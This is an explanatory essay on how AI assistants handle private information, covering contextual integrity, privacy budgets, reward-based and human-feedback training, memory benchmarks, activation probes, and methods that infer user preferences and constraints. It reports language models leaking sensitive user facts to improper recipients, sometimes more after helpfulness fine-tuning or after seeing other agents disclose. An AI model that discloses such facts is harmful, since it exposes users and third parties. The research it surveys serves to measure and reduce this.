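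Suppose Ms Okafor, a hospital patient, has an assistant built on a language model. The assistant sends the hospital's dietitian the message "Ms Okafor has type 2 diabetes" so the dietitian can plan her meals. Most people would find this appropriate. The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | New value | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Proper |
| Recipient | Her employer | Improper |
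| Sender | The assistant of the patient in the next bed, which overheard the diagnosis | Improper |
| Terms | The dietitian wants names for a mailing list about diet products | Improper |
| Subject | Her sister, who is not a patient and has not agreed | Improper |
| Type of information | Her divorce | Improper |

The message is worded identically in the rows for recipient, sender and terms. A second change can reverse the verdict again. For example, if Ms Okafor asks her assistant to tell her employer about the diabetes so that she can take breaks for injections, the employer becomes a proper recipient.

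A designer cannot decide which messages to allow by scoring each recipient and each type of information separately and checking whether the scores add up to more than a threshold. The assistant may send the diagnosis to the dietitian and news of the divorce to Ms Okafor's divorce lawyer, so each of these pairs must score above the threshold, and the four scores must total more than twice the threshold. It may not send news of the divorce to the dietitian or the diagnosis to the lawyer, so the same four scores must also total no more than twice the threshold, which is impossible. The designer therefore has to judge combinations, and with ten possible values for each of the five parameters there are 100,000 of them.

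### Why norms and budgets need each other

In differential privacy, a single ε limits what any output reveals, regardless of who receives it or why. Under the budget of ln 9 that capped a visitor's certainty at 90%, the dietitian, who needs the diagnosis, would learn too little, and the employer would learn far too much. The hospital could set a different ε for each recipient and purpose, but it would need the contextual norms to choose the values.

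*It Takes Two* (2026) connects the two ideas in a definition. For a task T, let A be the facts the assistant needs and may share, and D the facts it should not share. The assistant's policy π is ideal if it completes the task and

$$\pi(\cdot\mid A,D,T)=\pi(\cdot\mid A,T)$$

The assistant then writes exactly what it would have written if it had never seen D. In differential privacy terms, ε is zero for the facts in D and unlimited for those in A, and the task determines which facts belong in each. However, if the facts in A are correlated with those in D, as requests for an evening visit were with diabetes, the assistant can satisfy the equation and still reveal the diagnosis.

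A privacy budget also tracks how much a series of proper disclosures reveals in total, which judging each message separately does not. Suppose Ms Okafor's neighbour on the ward is having dialysis, and his assistant books his transport. Over a month it tells the transport clerk that he goes to the same building three mornings a week, that each visit takes four hours, that he must limit what he drinks, and that he needs a wheelchair on the way back. The clerk needs each of these facts. If each is five times as likely for a dialysis patient as for anyone else, and they are otherwise independent, the clerk's estimate that the man is on dialysis rises from 1% to 86%. Each message uses at least ln 5, or 1.61, of a privacy budget, so a budget of 5 would have blocked the fourth message at the latest.

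A defender of contextual integrity can correctly reply that the clerk has now received a diagnosis, and that this flow breaks the norm. But an assistant that checks each message separately can't detect that flow without a record of what it has already told the clerk. Researchers have begun to test for this kind of risk, and *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents a benchmark of latent privacy risks across sessions.

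### Training with lists of what to share

Lan and colleagues trained language models to follow contextual norms by reinforcement learning. They had no large collection of real cases, so they used another language model, GPT-4, to write synthetic ones:

1. They picked a scenario such as writing an email, one of ten domains such as healthcare or finance, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
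2. GPT-4 expanded each combination into short descriptions of a task, with its sender, recipient and subject, and listed the types of information that the task required and those that the principle restricted.
3. GPT-4 then wrote a realistic request with names and details, mixed the required and restricted items together without labels, and picked out keywords by which a program could recognise each item in an answer.

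This gave 590 examples for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test.

In training, the model first reasons in writing about whether each item is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and then writes its answer. A program searches the answer for keywords. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, the reward is

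$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

or −1 if the answer does not follow the required format. Suppose a booking requires three items, and the file also contains two restricted ones. An answer with all three required items and neither restricted one earns 1. Adding one restricted item lowers the reward to 0.5. Sharing everything earns 0, and so does sharing nothing, so the model cannot score well by being either careless or silent.

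The training algorithm has the model write several answers to each request and compares their rewards. If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect.

The table gives the percentage of test answers that met each condition before and after training.

| Model | No restricted items | All required items | Both |
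|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |

With 73 test cases, differences of a few points mean little, but leaks fell by far more than that. The training also helped on PrivacyLens, a separate test in which an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. Before training, 52.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful answers leaked something sensitive. Asking the model to reason about contextual integrity reduced this to 45.7%, and training reduced it to 33.9%. The model's helpfulness score stayed at about 2 out of 3.

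The reward's penalty for revealing a medical history depends on how many restricted items are in the file. It is 0.5 if there are two and 0.1 if there are ten. Within a file, the penalty is the same for a home address as for a psychiatric diagnosis. Lan and colleagues tried different weights for the two halves of the formula, but the weight on restricted items was the same for all of them. Counting restricted items four times as heavily as required ones lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall leakage on PrivacyLens only from 33.7% to 32.3%.

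The method also works much better on some models than on others. When *It Takes Two* repeated the training on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that met both conditions rose only from 26.0% to 26.9%. The paper attributes such failures to the reward, which gives the model a single number for the whole answer and doesn't indicate which item was wrong.

Its alternative, called SelfCI, has the model write explanations of why each item belongs in the answer or should stay out. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing, and another reads the reasons for withholding. The model learns to choose each word in a way that agrees with both copies, which amounts to aiming at

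$$\pi_{\text{target}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{share}}^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{withhold}}^{1-\lambda}$$

Suppose the next word could be the patient's name or her diagnosis. The first copy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.01. With λ = 0.5, their weights are 0.45 and 0.06. The name is now about seven times as likely as the diagnosis, although the first copy gave them nearly equal probabilities. With this method, 57.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers met both conditions.

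### Training on people's judgements

Both methods depend on GPT-4's lists of restricted items being correct, and a keyword search can also miss indirect disclosures. For example, if "diabetes" is the restricted keyword, an answer that mentions the patient's insulin passes. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward should come from people because human judgement helps define what a privacy violation is.

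Researchers generated scenarios in which an assistant has read emails, calendars and stored memories and must now send a message or take some other action. For each scenario, people compared two possible answers, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of answers and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. During training, a second language model reads the annotations for a scenario and uses them to compare the assistant's new answers. An answer much shorter than the originals loses points, because otherwise the assistant could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

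Tamber and colleagues tested the result on 200 other scenarios and trained the same models with the keyword reward. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind.

| Model and training | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6 | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, keyword reward | 42.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, human annotations | 41.2 | 48.8 | 28.1 |
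| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, keyword reward | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, human annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5, as released | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 |

Models trained on human annotations did better than those trained with the keyword reward, but the comparison favours them because their training scenarios came from the same source as the test. The keyword-reward models trained on the older GPT-4 examples. The leak rates also overstate leakage in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which language models had leaked. Still, GPT-5.5, which had the lowest leak rate of the six commercial models they tested, leaked in nearly a quarter of these scenarios.

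Their annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a given answer leaked information. Two working thermometers on the same motor would agree far more closely. Better training could bring an assistant closer to the majority's view, but on some messages the majority is slim, and the hospital would have to decide whose judgment the assistant should follow.

Training for other purposes can undo these gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be more helpful became worse at distinguishing necessary memories from inappropriate ones. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

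### Leakage over many tasks

An assistant that remembers its user across conversations collects facts that are useful in one task and inappropriate in another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests how assistants handle this. It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, covering health, money, housing, legal trouble and relationships. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to an emergency room. For a typical task, about 7 facts are necessary to share and 84 are inappropriate.

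GPT-5 labelled each fact ten times in each of three roles: a person who guards privacy closely, one who weighs it against benefits, and one who is unconcerned about it. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. The tested model then received all the facts and one task, and wrote a message. Another model checked which facts the message stated in full, so hints and partial disclosures did not count.

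Mireshghallah and colleagues count *violations* by fact rather than by message. A fact is violated if the model reveals it even once in a task where it should not. *Completeness* is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. The table shows the results with five messages per task.

| Model | Facts violated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
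| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the labels. The mistakes were often about how much detail to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it chose the right topic but gave too much detail, including 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaking 14% of the unnecessary ones.

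With one message per task, the share of facts that GPT-5 had leaked at least once rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. This share can only rise, because a leaked fact stays counted. The model wrote each message with no record of the earlier ones, so the increase does not mean that it grew careless with use. A small risk per message adds up, and a constant risk of about 0.25% per fact per task would also reach 9.6% after 40 tasks.

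Writing five messages for each task raised the figure to 25.1%. If all 200 messages had carried the same independent risk, about 40% of the facts would have leaked. So the repeated messages revealed some of the same facts again, but they also revealed many new ones, even though the instructions were identical. This accumulation is as serious for the user as a more careless model would be, because a landlord who has read about her suspended licence will not forget it.

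Another experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues gives better evidence that an assistant leaks more as it learns more. For five of the invented people, they kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added facts that were inappropriate to share. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same.

*It Takes Two* applied the same test to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26% of the facts, the one trained with the keyword reward 21%, and the one trained with SelfCI less than 5%. This is a large improvement, but the leak rate doesn't measure how useful the messages were, since an assistant could score zero by revealing nothing.

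Assistants that operate a computer have even more chances to leak information, because they carry it from one program to another. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a test in which an agent works in several live applications and must share some information and withhold the rest.

### Rules in developers' own documents

Companies that build language models also publish rules for how the models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a short list of hard constraints that the model must never break, such as not helping to make a biological weapon. The model has to weigh everything else, including privacy. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and what counts as private depends partly on context. In the spec's example, the model may give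 a public official's office telephone number but not the official's personal one.

A hard constraint works like one of Nozick's side constraints, and a value to be weighed works like a penalty of unspecified size. Weighing suits most personal information better, because a ban on disclosing diagnoses would block the message to the dietitian. But it leaves the decision to the model, and two models given the same text could weigh Ms Okafor's privacy differently. OpenAI's example leaves less room for judgement by showing a case on each side of the line, much as an annotated pair of answers does.

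Where a law applies, it can determine whether some disclosures are appropriate. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes one benchmark with cases based on HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, and another with flows of information from real court decisions. The paper argues that keeping information from the model is more reliable than trusting the model not to disclose it. An assistant that has never seen Ms Okafor's divorce papers cannot quote them to the dietitian. However, something then has to decide which information each task needs, and Lan and colleagues point out that useful and sensitive information is often too closely mixed to separate.

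### Changing one parameter

An assistant that withholds a diagnosis from an employer may be applying the norm, or it may have learned only that "diagnosis" and "employer" rarely belong in the same message. A tester can tell which by changing one parameter and checking whether the assistant's action changes when it should. The most useful cases are unusual ones, such as when Ms Okafor has asked her assistant to inform the employer, because an assistant that only matches familiar cases will get them wrong.

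CIMemories comes close to this test, since the same fact is necessary in some tasks and inappropriate in others. But each new task changes both the recipient and the purpose, so a mistake does not show which of the two the model failed to account for. Mireshghallah and colleagues also mention an earlier project, LLM-CI, which used factorial vignettes, short scenarios that combine the parameters systematically. Such scenarios can isolate one parameter, but they usually test only what a model says about a disclosure. Lan and colleagues cite PrivacyLens's finding that models' answers to privacy questions differ sharply from how the same models act, so the tester should look at the messages the assistant sends.

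The tester also has to run each version many times, because GPT-5 leaked different facts even when nothing had changed, so a single pair of messages could differ by chance. *Privacy Conductor* likewise reports that models' judgements about contextual norms shift with small variations.

An assistant's judgment should also stay the same when irrelevant details change. *Got a Secret?* (2026) placed agents in groups and found that seeing other agents disclose information made an agent more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable. The paper interprets this as a shift in what the agent takes the norm to be. People also learn norms from those around them, but disclosures by other assistants don't make it appropriate to share Ms Okafor's diagnosis with her employer.

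### Changing the rule without retraining

Suppose the hospital decides that dietitians should no longer receive diagnoses, only a code for the type of meal, and adds this rule to the assistant's instructions without retraining the network. An assistant that can apply a norm should now send the dietitian the code and still send the diagnosis to the diabetes nurse. One that has only memorised which messages earned rewards will either keep sending the dietitian the diagnosis or share less with everyone.

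Tamber and colleagues gave models revised instructions that put more emphasis on privacy. GPT-5.5's leaks fell from 23.3% to 14.5% of answers, and it omitted needed information about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.7's leaks fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. The small Qwen3-4B's leak rate barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.9%. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-5 with prompts at three levels of caution and found that whenever violations fell, completeness fell too.

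So the stronger models respond to a written instruction without retraining. But these instructions were to be more careful in general, which an assistant can do by saying less to everyone. Neither experiment tested whether reversing the rule for one recipient left the other verdicts unchanged, as the hospital would need to.

### Reading the network's activations

The remaining test looks inside the network. As a language model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from them. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, used probes of the form

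$$P(\text{appropriate})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The examples came in pairs, such as a doctor who discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist and a doctor who discusses it at a dinner party.

In every model, the best layer's probe perfectly separated the appropriate cases from the inappropriate ones. This could partly reflect the wording, since a probe could score well just by detecting mentions of dinner parties. Probes trained on these pairs also worked on ConfAIde, a separate set of privacy scenarios, which is stronger evidence than the perfect scores. On ConfAIde, the best probes ranked an appropriate case above an inappropriate one up to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

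Wang and colleagues then varied the type of information, the recipient or the terms one at a time, using five possible values for each. For each parameter, they found a part of the activations from which a classifier could distinguish the five values almost perfectly, but could predict the other two parameters no better than chance. The network therefore represents the recipient separately from the type of information. The experiment tested only whether the network represents such facts, for example that the recipient is a journalist, and not whether it can judge if a journalist may hear about Jordan's illness.

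The models' choices often did not follow the norms that probes could detect in their networks. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, revealed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenes. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenes, so if all the leaks came from the other half, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 scenes where it should have withheld the information. The norm did not reliably shape the model's choices, which a represented constraint must do.

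To test whether the activations could affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues pushed them by a fixed amount along the directions for all three parameters while the model wrote. Llama-3.1-8B's leaks in the role-play scenes fell from 42.5% to either 5% or 0.5%. The paper gives both figures, and its stated reduction of 98.8% matches the lower one. The model handled 90% of the scenes properly, so it had not stopped sharing altogether. On ConfAIde, a weaker push along all three directions lowered the model's leaks from 24.1% to 2.6%, but the same push along the recipient direction alone raised them to 62.6%. The method also failed on one of the four models, Llama-2, whose leaks on ConfAIde rose from 23.7% to 43.3% with the full-strength push.

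## Human preferences as goals, as limits and as evidence of rules

Ms Okafor has left hospital, and her assistant now books her taxis to the clinic. The car arrives sooner if the assistant sends the taxi company her live location, but she dislikes sharing it and usually taps "Don't share". To build an assistant that respects her preference, the designer has to decide what that tap means.

Ms Okafor's preference for keeping her location private could express a *goal*, like her preference for not waiting in the rain. The assistant should then weigh one against the other. If sharing her location brought the car half an hour sooner, she might be glad that the assistant had shared it.

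A passenger's preference not to share her location could set a *limit* on what others may do. The taxi company's agent could serve hundreds of passengers slightly better if it knew where everyone was, but the company may not weigh those gains against her preference, because the location is hers to withhold. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a similar case, in which a parent bars some films from a child's recommender system, even if recommending them would earn the system a high reward.

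Or it could be *evidence* of an unwritten rule. Suppose she always turns sharing off on trips to her sister's flat but often leaves it on elsewhere. Her sister is hiding from a violent ex-husband, and the family keeps the address secret. Nobody has told the assistant this, but it could infer from the pattern that there is a rule.

The difference matters when circumstances change. A large enough benefit outweighs a dislike, but not the limit or the family's rule. Ms Okafor may stop minding, and she can lift the limit by consenting, but the rule about her sister's address still holds because it protects her sister.

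### Learning a score from choices

*Preference learning* treats a preference as a goal. People choose between pairs of options, and a program fits a score u that explains their choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to training language models this way, explains that the method is meant for tasks where it is hard to design a reward directly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which also fitted the utility in the Craftax experiment. Written out in full, it is

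$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}=\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

Suppose Ms Okafor chooses between two taxis that differ only in arrival time, and she picks the one that arrives ten minutes sooner 73% of the time. In the model, this corresponds to a score difference of 1, so each minute saved adds 0.1. The assistant then offers a taxi that arrives five minutes sooner but receives her location, and she declines it 80% of the time. This corresponds to a difference of ln 4, or 1.39, in favour of declining. Since the five minutes add 0.5, sharing her location must lower the score by 1.89, as much as about 19 minutes of extra waiting. The model predicts that she would share her location 89% of the time for a taxi that comes 40 minutes sooner.

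This works well for an ordinary dislike. But suppose she receives twenty of the five-minute offers and declines them all. The model then fits better the higher the penalty for sharing, so there is no best value. In practice designers keep scores from growing without limit, and the fitted penalty might settle at 5. Someone with a penalty of 5 would decline all twenty offers with a probability of 80%, and someone who never shares would certainly decline them all. The twenty refusals are therefore only 1.25 times as likely under a prohibition as under this strong dislike. Yet if sharing her location would bring a taxi an hour sooner, which is worth 6, an assistant that maximises the fitted score would share it, and a prohibition would forbid this.

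More five-minute offers would hardly help distinguish the two. A single offer of an hour would help more, and so would a button marked "Never". No finite score can represent "never", so the designer would have to store that answer separately, as a forbidden action. Scores are also unreliable for cases nobody has compared, as with the fitted utility that ranked three violations above one.

Lambert lists further reasons to doubt that choices reveal a stable score. The way a screen displays the options affects what people choose, and their preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples. A score also combines several concerns into one number. Ms Okafor's 1.89 might include a fear of being followed, irritation with the company and loyalty to her sister, and a promise to delete the data would affect each of these differently.

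### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Another line of research looks for rules in what people do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known task and reward, then ask which prohibition would best explain why people act differently from what the reward alone predicts. They assume that people choose roughly well, so that the probability of a course of action ξ rises with its reward:

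$$P(\xi)\;\propto\;e^{R(\xi)}\quad\text{if the rules allow }\xi,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose Ms Okafor can book in three ways, and each step costs her 1 point.

| Way of booking | Steps | Predicted share with no rules | Predicted share if sharing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share her location | 1 | 86.7% | 0% |
| Type the address | 3 | 11.7% | 88.1% |
| Telephone | 5 | 1.6% | 11.9% |

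She types the address on all twenty trips. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It rules out any prohibition that she has broken, which here means a ban on typing.
2. Of the remaining candidates, it adds the one that removes the most predicted behaviour. A ban on sharing removes 86.7% and a ban on telephoning only 1.6%, so it adds the ban on sharing.
3. It recalculates the predictions and repeats, until the next ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

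The measure of fit is the *KL divergence* between the predicted and the observed behaviour, which is zero when they match. In this example the ban on sharing lowers it from 2.14 to 0.13. Adding a ban on telephoning would lower it by another 0.13, to zero. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, so the algorithm would add this ban too, although Ms Okafor avoids telephoning only because it takes longer. The threshold is necessary because forbidding everything she has not done gives the best possible fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same idea with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints.

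Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found the rules that had shaped the routes but missed a ban on moving up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and that move would have been rare even without the ban. They then used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people's routes through the empty room, and the algorithm then inferred from the routes around the obstacle that something blocked the middle of the room. It also wrongly marked three other places as forbidden.

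The method requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If Ms Okafor shares her location by accident on one trip out of twenty, the algorithm can no longer infer that sharing is forbidden. It also cannot infer a rule that she never has reason to break. If she has not yet visited a divorce lawyer, the algorithm cannot learn from her trips that she would want to hide such a visit.

### The two-step detour

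Typing the address adds two steps, each with a cost of 1. If sharing is forbidden, she has to type it. If sharing is allowed but carries a penalty p, sharing costs 1 + p and typing costs 3, so a person who always picks the lowest-cost option types whenever p is above 2. If she chooses this way, a penalty of 2.1, a penalty of 2,000 and a prohibition all explain her twenty trips equally well. If people choose with some randomness, her trips are evidence against penalties just above 2. With a penalty of 3, for example, she would have shared on about a quarter of the trips. But large penalties remain as hard to tell from a prohibition as in the taxi comparison.

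The ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant faces only choices like those it has observed. But if Ms Okafor collapses in the street and an ambulance needs her location, an assistant that has mistaken her dislike for a prohibition will withhold it. If the assistant has instead mistaken the family's rule for a dislike, it might reveal her sister's address in return for a large discount. Ordinary trips provide no evidence about what to do in either case.

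Better demonstrations can narrow the range. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where demonstrators start and finish so that their routes reduce uncertainty about the constraint. An assistant could similarly make typing take ten steps longer than sharing. If Ms Okafor still typed, the penalty would have to be above 10. However, each such test only raises the lower bound, so no number of them can prove a prohibition. The tests also pressure her to give up her privacy, and asking her would be quicker.

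*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for inferring penalties instead of prohibitions. The method gives each feature of an action a penalty, which it subtracts from the known reward. It then compares how often the feature appears in the demonstrations with how often it would appear if people acted on the current penalties. If Ms Okafor would share on 30% of trips under the current penalties but actually shares on 10%, the method raises the penalty for sharing.

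To compare their results with prohibitions, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden:

$$\zeta=\sigma\Big(\frac{\text{penalty}-s}{s}\Big)$$

Here s is a typical spread of the rewards. They treat anything with a ζ of at least 0.6 as forbidden, because that threshold gave the best results in their tests. It corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4s. If s were 2, a penalty of 2.7 would count as a dislike and one of 2.9 as a prohibition, although Ms Okafor's behaviour might give no sign of such a boundary. The conversion is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether she means a dislike or a prohibition.

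With this threshold, the method recovered prohibitions about as well as, or better than, Scobee and Sastry's. It also worked when actions failed 10% of the time, and penalties learned on one grid helped an agent learn faster on another. But every true penalty in these tests was 50 points, while each step took away about 4. Avoiding a penalty was therefore worth a detour of twelve steps. A 9-by-9 grid seldom requires one that long, so the tests hardly distinguished penalties from prohibitions.

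An agent that has learned a limit can still break it when it combines the limit with its own goal. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to combine the two, including a weighted average of two policies. If one policy shares Ms Okafor's location 88% of the time and the other never does, an equal mixture shares it 44% of the time. This can be acceptable if the limit expresses a dislike, but it violates a prohibition. The paper also tests a model from psychology in which attention switches between the goal and the constraints. In 100 simulated grids, this model took shorter routes than the weighted average and broke fewer constraints. The aim was to imitate human trade-offs, but the demonstrations came from computed policies, and the researchers left experiments with people to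 future work.

### Learning limits from safe examples only

Much of the later work is aimed at robots, whose movements are too complicated to cover with a list of candidate bans. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on Scobee and Sastry's method, and many later methods have required the learner to explore or to train on data that includes violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They train two neural networks using only safe demonstrations, one to predict the effects of actions and the other to represent the constraint. They slightly alter the demonstrator's actions, use the first network to predict the results, and keep the alterations that would have earned more reward. The second network learns to mark these as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed.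 Another term in its training checks that no small change could improve a demonstration without breaking the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the main rival method, which was also trained on data that could contain violations. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the inferred constraints violated the true ones 35% to 97% less often than the rival method's policies. For one four-legged robot, violations averaged 2.8 steps in every 1,000, compared with 87.5 for the rival method, though the rival's results varied widely between runs.

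The method depends on the theorem that if a demonstrator acted optimally and an alternative would have earned more reward, the alternative must have broken a constraint. This is reasonable for a robot near a wall, because the reward covers everything that matters except the wall. For Ms Okafor, the method would classify sharing as forbidden if it saved her even one step, because it assumes that the known reward is complete and so rules out a dislike the designer did not know about. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward among their method's limitations. The method is therefore a good way to find limits if the designer already knows what people want.

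### Preferences that are hidden or change

An agent can treat a person's preference as unknown rather than guess it. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed doing this with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on the probabilities of the possible states. The hidden part of the state is what people consider ethical, and one of the agent's actions is to ask them about it.

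In one deliberately absurd example, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Baking earns 1 point if it is ethical, and killing earns 3 if it is ethical. An agent that cannot ask which is ethical does better by killing, which earns an average of 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for baking. An agent that can ask will ask first and then do whatever is ethical, earning an average of 2.

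The same calculation shows when Ms Okafor's assistant should ask. Suppose that sharing her location gains 1 point if she doesn't mind and loses 3 if she does, not sharing gains 0, and asking her loses 0.2. If she minds with probability p, sharing is worth 1 − 4p on average, and asking first is worth 0.8 − p. The assistant should share without asking if p is below about 7%, ask if p is between 7% and 80%, and keep her location private without asking if p is above 80%.

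Her answer will also go out of date. If there is a 5% chance each week that she changes her mind, p rises to 5% one week after she says she doesn't mind, and to 9.5% after two. The assistant should therefore ask again after two weeks. A fixed reward cannot represent this change. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning treats the reward for a given action in a given state as unchanging, while people's preferences constantly drift.

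Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, train agents for preferences and cost limits that both drift. The agent has several objectives, and the user's preference is a set of weights on them that add up to 1. At each step the agent receives a reported set of weights and a reported cost limit, either of which may be out of date or wrong. A neural network with a memory reads the recent history and produces its own estimate of both, along with a measure of uncertainty, u. The agent then combines the reported weight ω̂ with the estimate ω′:

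$$\tilde\omega=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\omega+\alpha\,\omega',\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}e^{-u}$$

Suppose Ms Okafor's settings give privacy a weight of 0.3, the weight inferred from the history is 0.7, and α_max is 0.8. If the uncertainty is low, at 0.1, the combined weight is 0.59. If the uncertainty is 2, the combined weight is 0.34, close to her settings. The cost limit is combined in a similar way. The penalty for exceeding it, which is similar to the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, depends on the combined limit and the history.

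How much history the agent should read depends on how fast preferences drift. A longer record averages out more noise but includes more old preferences. Bui and Huynh show that the best length is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the rate of drift, so if preferences drift eight times as fast, the agent should read a quarter as much.

BECON was tested on eight drifting tasks, seven with simulated robots and one that controls a building's energy use. It scored higher than the best of three rival methods on every task, by 0.7% to 32% (median about 10%). It never exceeded the cost limit, but this is weak evidence of how well it handles constraints, because the rival methods also had no violations in 21 of their 24 results.

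The preferences in these tests were program-generated numbers, and the agent had limited evidence about them. In Bui and Huynh's definition of the problem, rewards and costs depend on what the agent does, not on what the user currently wants. The history therefore contains no evidence of her wishes except her earlier reports. BECON can correct a noisy or delayed setting, but it could not infer that Ms Okafor objects to location sharing if her settings had never reflected that objection.

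BECON also limits the cost of each step but not the total cost. An assistant allowed to lose 0.1 of privacy per booking can do so at every booking for years. Bui and Huynh acknowledge this and say that a cumulative limit would require adding the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does.

### Whether satisfying preferences is enough

If an agent could learn everyone's preferences and keep up with them, it might seem to need no separate ethical constraints. The argument runs as follows:

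1. Disclosing information is wrong only if it goes against what people want.
2. People's choices and answers reveal what they want.
3. A score can represent what they want, and an agent can maximise it.
4. An agent that maximises this score will therefore disclose information only when doing so is right.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general outlook "preferentist" and argue against it. One of their objections is that people cannot rank some of their values. Ms Okafor might be unable to choose between her sister's secrecy and her own safety on a late journey home. The Bradley–Terry model would give each choice a 50% chance, and therefore equal scores. If the two options really were equal to her, a small improvement to one of them, such as a taxi that came one minute sooner, should decide her choice, but it would not.

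A more practical difficulty is that the information at stake is often about someone other than the user. When Ms Okafor shares her location from her sister's flat, the sister bears most of the risk, and nobody has asked her. A score fitted to users' choices omits the sister's preferences, however accurately it predicts those choices.

If the agent adds up everyone's preferences, as a defender of preferences might propose, it can still sacrifice one person to many. If sharing saves 1,000 passengers a minute each, at 0.1 points a minute, their total gain of 100 points outweighs the sister's loss of 50. The sum also assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's, which Lambert notes is disputed. The defender could instead give the sister a veto. That protects her, but it makes her preference a limit on other people's goals, and the agent is no longer simply maximising a score.

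People's choices don't reveal what they want when they don't understand what they are choosing. Suppose that each time Ms Okafor shares the data from a taxi trip, the company's estimate of the odds that she is having cancer treatment is multiplied by 1.5. If the company starts at 1%, one trip raises its estimate to 1.5%, which she might reasonably accept for a quicker car. If each trip is independent evidence, twelve trips raise the estimate to 57%, which she never agreed to, although she agreed to share each trip.

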